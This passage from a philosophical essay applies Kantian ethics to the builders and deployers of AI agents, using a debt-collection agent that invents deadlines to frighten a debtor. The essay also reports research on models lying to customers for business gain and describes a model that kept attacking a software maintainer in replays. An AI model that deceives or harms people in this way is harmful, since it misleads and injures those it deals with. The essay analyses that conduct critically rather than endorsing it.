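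This shows that engineers could build in such limits, but it doesn't show why they should. Talbot and his co-authors could agree that a dog can learn many kinds of rules and still ask why anyone should teach it these. The natural answer is that the debtor has a claim against the people who set the agent on her. Talbot and his co-authors already accept this, which is step 5, so the disagreement is about what the builders may do.

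### How small a chance is small enough

Talbot and his co-authors suggested that builders often have considerable freedom. As Francis and Karhu report the argument, the duty not to impose a possible harm may weaken faster than the probability of the harm falls, while the reason to provide a possible benefit weakens only in proportion to its probability. So it might be wrong to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, but permissible to impose a 0.01% chance of death for a 0.01% chance of curing them. A self-driving car will very rarely have to choose between respecting rights and producing the best result, so its programmer might be allowed to ignore rights in those cases.

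Francis and Karhu find it surprising that reasons against harming should behave so differently from reasons for helping. They also point out that manufacturers don't sell one car. If each car has a 0.01% chance of facing such a choice and a company sells 100,000 of them, the chance that none ever does is

0.9999^100,000 ≈ 0.0045%

The company should expect about ten such cases. Talbot's argument might excuse a hobbyist with one car, but it hardly excuses a company. Firms that deploy language models are in the company's position on a much larger scale.

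A Kantian would object even in the hobbyist's case. Suppose a clerk resolves to invent a deadline if a debtor ever owes more than a million euros. None of the firm's debtors comes close, so the clerk will probably never do it, but the principle is as bad as it would be if they all owed that much. Probability matters a great deal for harm that someone risks as a side effect, but much less for a plan to deceive or kill someone when the opportunity comes.

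### Programming a disposition

If builders remain bound by the rules for people, the simplest guideline is to program a machine to do what a person should do in its place. Francis and Karhu call a version of this the Reduction to Acts Thesis. Under this thesis, people may program a system to do something in a given situation if and only if an impartial human would be permitted to do it there.

They count two acts as the same type if they have the same morally relevant effects. A Kantian might reject this definition, since Kant's two merchants produce the same effects. But their objections to the thesis don't depend on it and still need an answer.

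Programming a machine gives it a disposition, which is different from acting in advance. Someone who programs a car to brake hard for pedestrians hasn't yet made it brake, and the car may meet a dozen pedestrians in its path or none. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that a disposition can have effects of its own when other people can see it. He argued that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally if others will then treat one better.

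In Francis and Karhu's example, a future police department replaces its hostage negotiators with robots programmed to attack at once with lethal force, which would predictably kill the hostages along with the kidnappers. The department announces this publicly. Would-be kidnappers know they would almost certainly die, so in all likelihood nobody takes hostages. Francis and Karhu think this programming may well be permissible, although an officer who steered a robot into killing the hostages in a real kidnapping would be doing wrong. If they are right, the Reduction to Acts Thesis is false.

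The department's plan is very different from Kant's example of the false promise, because it works only if everybody knows about it, while the borrower has to hide his plan from the lender. The kidnappers are deterred by the prospect of their own deaths, not the hostages', so the department doesn't obviously use the hostages. But it does put them in danger, and whether it may do that seems to depend on how sure it can be that nobody will ever take a hostage. One kidnapper who hadn't heard of the policy would be enough to cause a massacre. Francis and Karhu set a similar condition for building a doomsday machine that would destroy the world after a nuclear attack. They defend it only where rival states are certain to be rational and nothing can go wrong.

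### The Medical Robot

Their other counterexample, in which publicity plays no part, involves three unconscious patients with the same rare disease. Ali, Bianca and Annabelle have blood types A, B and AB. The disease will soon reach stage A, B or AB, with equal probability, and the stage will be the same in all three patients. Each stage is harmless to the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. A drug would cure the two who would otherwise die and kill the one who would otherwise live. A medical robot can give the drug to all three patients or to none.

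Suppose first that the disease has reached stage A. A doctor who now tells the robot to give the drug knowingly kills Ali, who was safe, to save Bianca and Annabelle. Most people will balk at this.

Suppose the disease hasn't yet progressed and someone has to decide, irreversibly, whether to program the robot to give the drug when it does. Programming it to do so would lower each patient's chance of dying from 2/3 to 1/3. This seems permissible, even though the robot will then do what the doctor is not permitted to do.

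An opponent can appeal to a principle from the economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. If you know you would rank one option above another however the facts turned out, you should rank it higher now. The programmer knows that somebody will be in Ali's position, and that killing that person would be wrong once the programmer knew who it was.

Francis and Karhu answer that hardly anyone lives by this principle. Lorries deliver aspirin for headaches, and the extra traffic is bound to kill a few people. Most of us think preventing a death matters more than curing any number of headaches, yet we don't want to stop the deliveries. They also argue directly, using a case with three separate drugs that each affect only one patient. Giving Ali his drug before anyone knows the stage cuts his risk from 2/3 to 1/3 and makes no difference to the others, so it is as reasonable as a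 risky operation for a deadly cancer. The same is true of Bianca and Annabelle. But giving all three drugs has the same result as giving the shared one.

This is a good argument, and a Kantian has little reason to resist it, because no one is used in the Medical Robot case. Ali's death doesn't help the other two patients, who would recover just as well if he had never been admitted. He gets the drug only because the robot can't leave him out. Killing him may still be wrong, but the mere-means test doesn't forbid it.

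### Being better off and having agreed

Francis and Karhu say that the drug is in each patient's interest *ex ante*, that is, before anyone knows who will benefit. Having an interest in the drug is different from consenting to it. If Ali woke up, understood his chances and refused, the drug would be as much in his interest as before, but nobody could presume his consent. While he is unconscious, presuming it seems fair, for the same reason that Kleingeld lets a rescuer presume a collapsed jogger's consent. It would not be fair once the doctor knew that the drug would kill him. A theory based on consent can therefore explain much of the difference between programming the drug and giving it later.

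The gap between interest and consent is wider when a plan uses people. The philosopher Johann Frick describes an automatic process that would choose ten of a hundred paralysed children by a fair lottery, perform lethal experiments on them, and use the results to cure the other ninety. If a 90% chance of life without paralysis is better for each child than the certainty of life with it, the process is in every child's interest before the lottery. Frick thinks that starting it would still be wrong, and few readers will disagree.

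Frick argues that each stage of a procedure must be justifiable to everyone when it happens, including the stages a machine carries out. This requirement would also rule out the Medical Robot. Francis and Karhu reply that there is nothing to justify when a machine acts. In their view, only people's decisions to program and deploy it need justifying.

Francis and Karhu test Frick's explanation with a variation. A doctor presses a button that kills ten children at random, and only afterwards uses their bodies for research, to which none of the children object. No stage after the button press imposes anything on a known child, but pressing the button seems just as wrong as starting the automatic process. Francis and Karhu suggest that if both are wrong, it is because killing children in order to use their bodies is especially wrong.

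Only the doctor who plans the experiments needs the children who die, and the mere-means test was made to identify that wrong. A Kantian can therefore accept the verdict on the Medical Robot and still forbid the experiments. Francis and Karhu's position allows this. They claim only that a plan has some justification if it is in everyone's interest, and they cite other philosophers' examples of plans that meet this condition but still seem wrong, such as programming a machine to kill healthy people for their organs.

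False deadlines could also pass the test of interest. Suppose the firm uses the extra money from them to lower every debtor's fees, so that each debtor can expect to come out ahead. The debtors might even have agreed to this if asked, as poker players agree to let each other bluff. But nobody asked them, so the practice still fails on any account that requires actual consent.

Francis and Karhu's argument has another limit. If the hospital's staff can stop the robot after the disease has reached stage A, they are back in the position of the doctor who knows that Ali will die. Francis and Karhu consider restricting their claim to machines that nobody can interfere with later. They also consider whether people might be entitled to leave a program running if it was fair to everyone beforehand, as we stick to the result of a fair lottery. Most software is easy to interfere with. The manager of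 the collection firm, for example, can switch the agent off or read its emails at any time.

### What the designer's maxim is

Not knowing who the victim will be can justify imposing a risk, but a designer can still use people without knowing who they are. Kant's borrower has his maxim before he has chosen a lender. Someone who posts the same fraudulent letter to every house in a street doesn't know who will answer, but uses whoever does. A designer's plan can likewise include "the debtors", whoever they turn out to be. It can also require the consent of people the designer will never meet, just as Kleingeld's careful researcher intends to use only volunteers before she knows who will volunteer.

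Cases in which the system learned its harmful conduct are harder. Francis and Karhu discuss only behaviour that the programmer intended, and their argument relies on knowing in advance what the machine will do, so it does not cover these cases. Porter (2021) regards harms that nobody foresaw as a serious problem for the common-sense view that some human being is morally responsible for whatever an autonomous system does.

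For a Kantian, though, a trainer who foresaw no lies still had a maxim. It might be "I will reward whatever brings in money, in order to bring in money." That plan involves the debtors, since the money is theirs, but it does not depend on their consent. By Kleingeld's criterion, the trainer therefore uses them merely as means, even if the finished system happens to send honest letters.

Maxims come with many limits that nobody states. A manager who tells a new clerk to recover as much as possible doesn't need to rule out burglary, because the manager can rely on the clerk to share that limit. An engineer who knows how reward training works can't rely on a reward to contain such limits. An engineer who really had a principle of honesty would therefore be expected to include it in the reward, the training examples or at least the tests before release.

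Developers and deployers can also have different maxims. Francis and Karhu adapt a case from the philosopher Robert Sparrow in which programmers build a weapon that selects targets liberally, on the explicit understanding that the army will use it only where there are no civilians. The army then uses it among civilians, so the fault presumably lies with the army. A firm that bought a language model on the condition that the model not be used to deceive anyone, and then told it to bluff, would be in the army's position.

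Cases with no explicit understanding are probably more common. The firm may assume that the developers have made the model honest, while the developers assume that the firm will check the emails. Each could then truthfully say it never intended a lie. But neither has made its use of the debtors conditional on anything, because each has left that to the other.

### Whether a company can have a maxim

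The same gap can exist within one company. A tester may know that the model gives debtors false deadlines, a sales manager may know that clients are pleased with the money it recovers, and a director may know only that the product is profitable. Perhaps none of them has the maxim "we will sell a model that frightens debtors with false deadlines, because it recovers more", which leaves the question of whether the company itself could have it.

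Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that companies can have intentions. A company has a structure that determines who decides what and which decisions count as the company's own. When employees act within that structure, French thought, we can truly describe what they do as the company acting for its own reasons. Manuel Velasquez replied in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983) that only the members form intentions and carry them out, so there is no further agent to blame.

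Voting gives French's side some support. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss cases like that of a board that will release a product only if it is both safe and profitable.

| | Is it safe? | Is it profitable? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

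If the board votes separately on whether the product is safe and whether it is profitable, and follows the results, the company releases the product for both reasons, although two of the three directors were against releasing it. Only Director A accepts both reasons. The company's reasons can therefore differ from those of most of the people who run it, though this doesn't prove that the company has a will.

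O'Neill would apply Kant's test to corporations because they have procedures for making decisions. A company can also write down a principle, notice when it has broken that principle and change what it does. No one has shown that a language model can do all this reliably. But a company has no feelings, so anyone who follows Schönecker in denying machines a will because they can't feel respect has to deny companies one too. Someone who grants maxims to companies but not to machines could say that people who understand a company's principles carry out its procedures.

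Seumas Miller, a philosopher who works on institutions, gives a reason not to treat the debt-collection agent as one more member of the firm. Occupying a role in an organisation means being subject to its authority and having the rights and duties of the role, which often depend on moral rights and duties. If robots aren't moral agents, that is itself an obstacle to their holding such roles in any deep sense. A firm can share the blame with a clerk who lies, but not with a machine that isn't a moral agent.

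Velasquez's view does not excuse everyone either. Somebody may have arranged for the tester's reports never to reach the director. If they did so because the director would have had to stop the sales, then at least one person acted on a maxim that a Kantian can judge.

### Principles that companies write for their models

Some companies now publish the principles they want their models to act on, and these look like the best available evidence of a designer's maxim. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, even though Claude doesn't represent that side, which is close to what the debtor needs. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, within boundaries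 that OpenAI sets. A Kantian would ask how far this protects someone like the debtor, who gives the agent no instructions and whose intentions it was not deployed to serve.

Researchers have written principles that come closer to Kant's. The deontological constitution in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* bars treating persons merely as instruments of other people's goals. It also bars breaking a moral constraint to prevent someone else from committing the same wrong or a worse one. Writing the constitution required taking sides on disputed points or leaving them open. One of its articles, for example, allows moderate deontologists to make exceptions in a catastrophe, which Kant's perfect duties do not.

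A document like this describes how Anthropic wants a model to behave, as in "Claude should not deceive people", whereas Anthropic's own maxim concerns what Anthropic does. That maxim would be something like "we will train our models to be honest, in order to…", and the document can't establish the purpose. It might be that people deserve the truth or that dishonest products lose customers, which are the motives of Kant's two merchants. O'Neill's warning about the "prettified version" of an intention applies to published principles as much as to private excuses. Better evidence would come from what a company does when following its principles would lose it money, for instance when tests show that a profitable model lies.

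Could the principles be the model's own instead? D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, sets out three conditions for a morally aligned system. Its rules must have a good claim to be called moral, it must be able to apply them to almost anything it might do with reasonable speed and accuracy, and they must guide its behaviour to a large degree. A system that weighted moral permissibility at 0.2 and the efficient use of resources at 0.8 would not qualify.

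Published constitutions probably meet the condition about moral content. Claude Mythos 5 failed the condition about guidance when it continued attacking a software maintainer in replays where it was told he was real. Even a model that met all three conditions might not have a maxim in Kant's sense, because D'Alessandro would count a system as meeting them if it had merely learned to imitate people's moral judgments, as long as those judgments guided its actions. But principles that don't guide a model's actions can't be its maxim on anybody's account.

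A company that has published a principle, such as a rule against deception, can't later claim that it never considered the matter. If its own tests show the model breaking the rule and it sells the model for debt collection anyway, the rule counts against it.

### What the collection firm would have to have done

The firm used the debtor in the innocent sense, since it wanted money and planned to get it from her. When she ran up the bill, she agreed to pay it, and that agreement covers an ordinary reminder but not a false threat. Whether the firm used her merely as a means therefore depends on how the manager came to collect her money with a false threat.

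A manager who intended the deception would be using the debtors merely as means, even though a machine chose the words. If the manager picked this agent because it was good at bluffing, then the manager used every debtor who fell for a bluff, including those the manager never knew by name.

Suppose instead that the manager reads some of the emails in the second week, sees that the deadlines are invented, and leaves the agent running. In the example of the hundred notices, false deadlines brought in an extra $1,000. A manager who keeps the agent running for that money is counting on the debtors' false beliefs. Another manager might just be too busy to change the instructions, and would be equally happy with honest emails. On the formal definitions of intention, this second manager foresees the deception without intending it. O'Neill would still count it as intended, because the manager could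 predict it. Kleingeld has a further reason to reject the excuse of being too busy. The manager is still using the debtors to get money, and now knows that the agent is doing it in a way the debtors never agreed to.

If the manager never looked, that neglect can be enough to make a collection firm's use of its debtors mere use. The firm uses its debtors every working day, whereas Kleingeld's negligent mine owner doesn't use the neighbour whose well he poisons, and his neglect wouldn't change that. The firm's position is closer to that of the man in Kleingeld's other example, whose false belief that a woman wants sex with him is no excuse.

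How much the manager is to blame for not knowing depends on what there was to notice. Researchers have found that some models readily lie to customers when lying serves a business goal, while others hardly ever do. A firm that chose its model without checking its record, told it to recover as much as possible and let it send emails that nobody read has little excuse. It asked for lawful conduct but took no steps to find out whether the model complied. If an invented deadline slipped through at a firm that had chosen a model with a good record, forbidden such deadlines and read a sample of the emails every week, the firm's belief that it was treating the debtor honestly would be false but reasonable, and on Kleingeld's account that excuses it. The firm might still owe her something, as a shop owes a refund to a customer overcharged by a faulty till.

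It is harder to show that the developers used her. They wanted to sell a model, and her payment to a firm they had never heard of did not further that plan. If they trained the model to persuade by any means because collection firms would pay more for it, then debtors were part of their plan, and the developers used them. If they never considered whom the model would be used on, they used nobody but were still at fault, like the mine owner.

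On Monday the manager opens the email and learns that there was no deadline. The manager can tell the debtor this and offer to return the €600 until she has paid her rent. If the manager says nothing because it is convenient to have the money, the manager, not the agent, has decided that the firm will keep it by means of a falsehood it now knows about.
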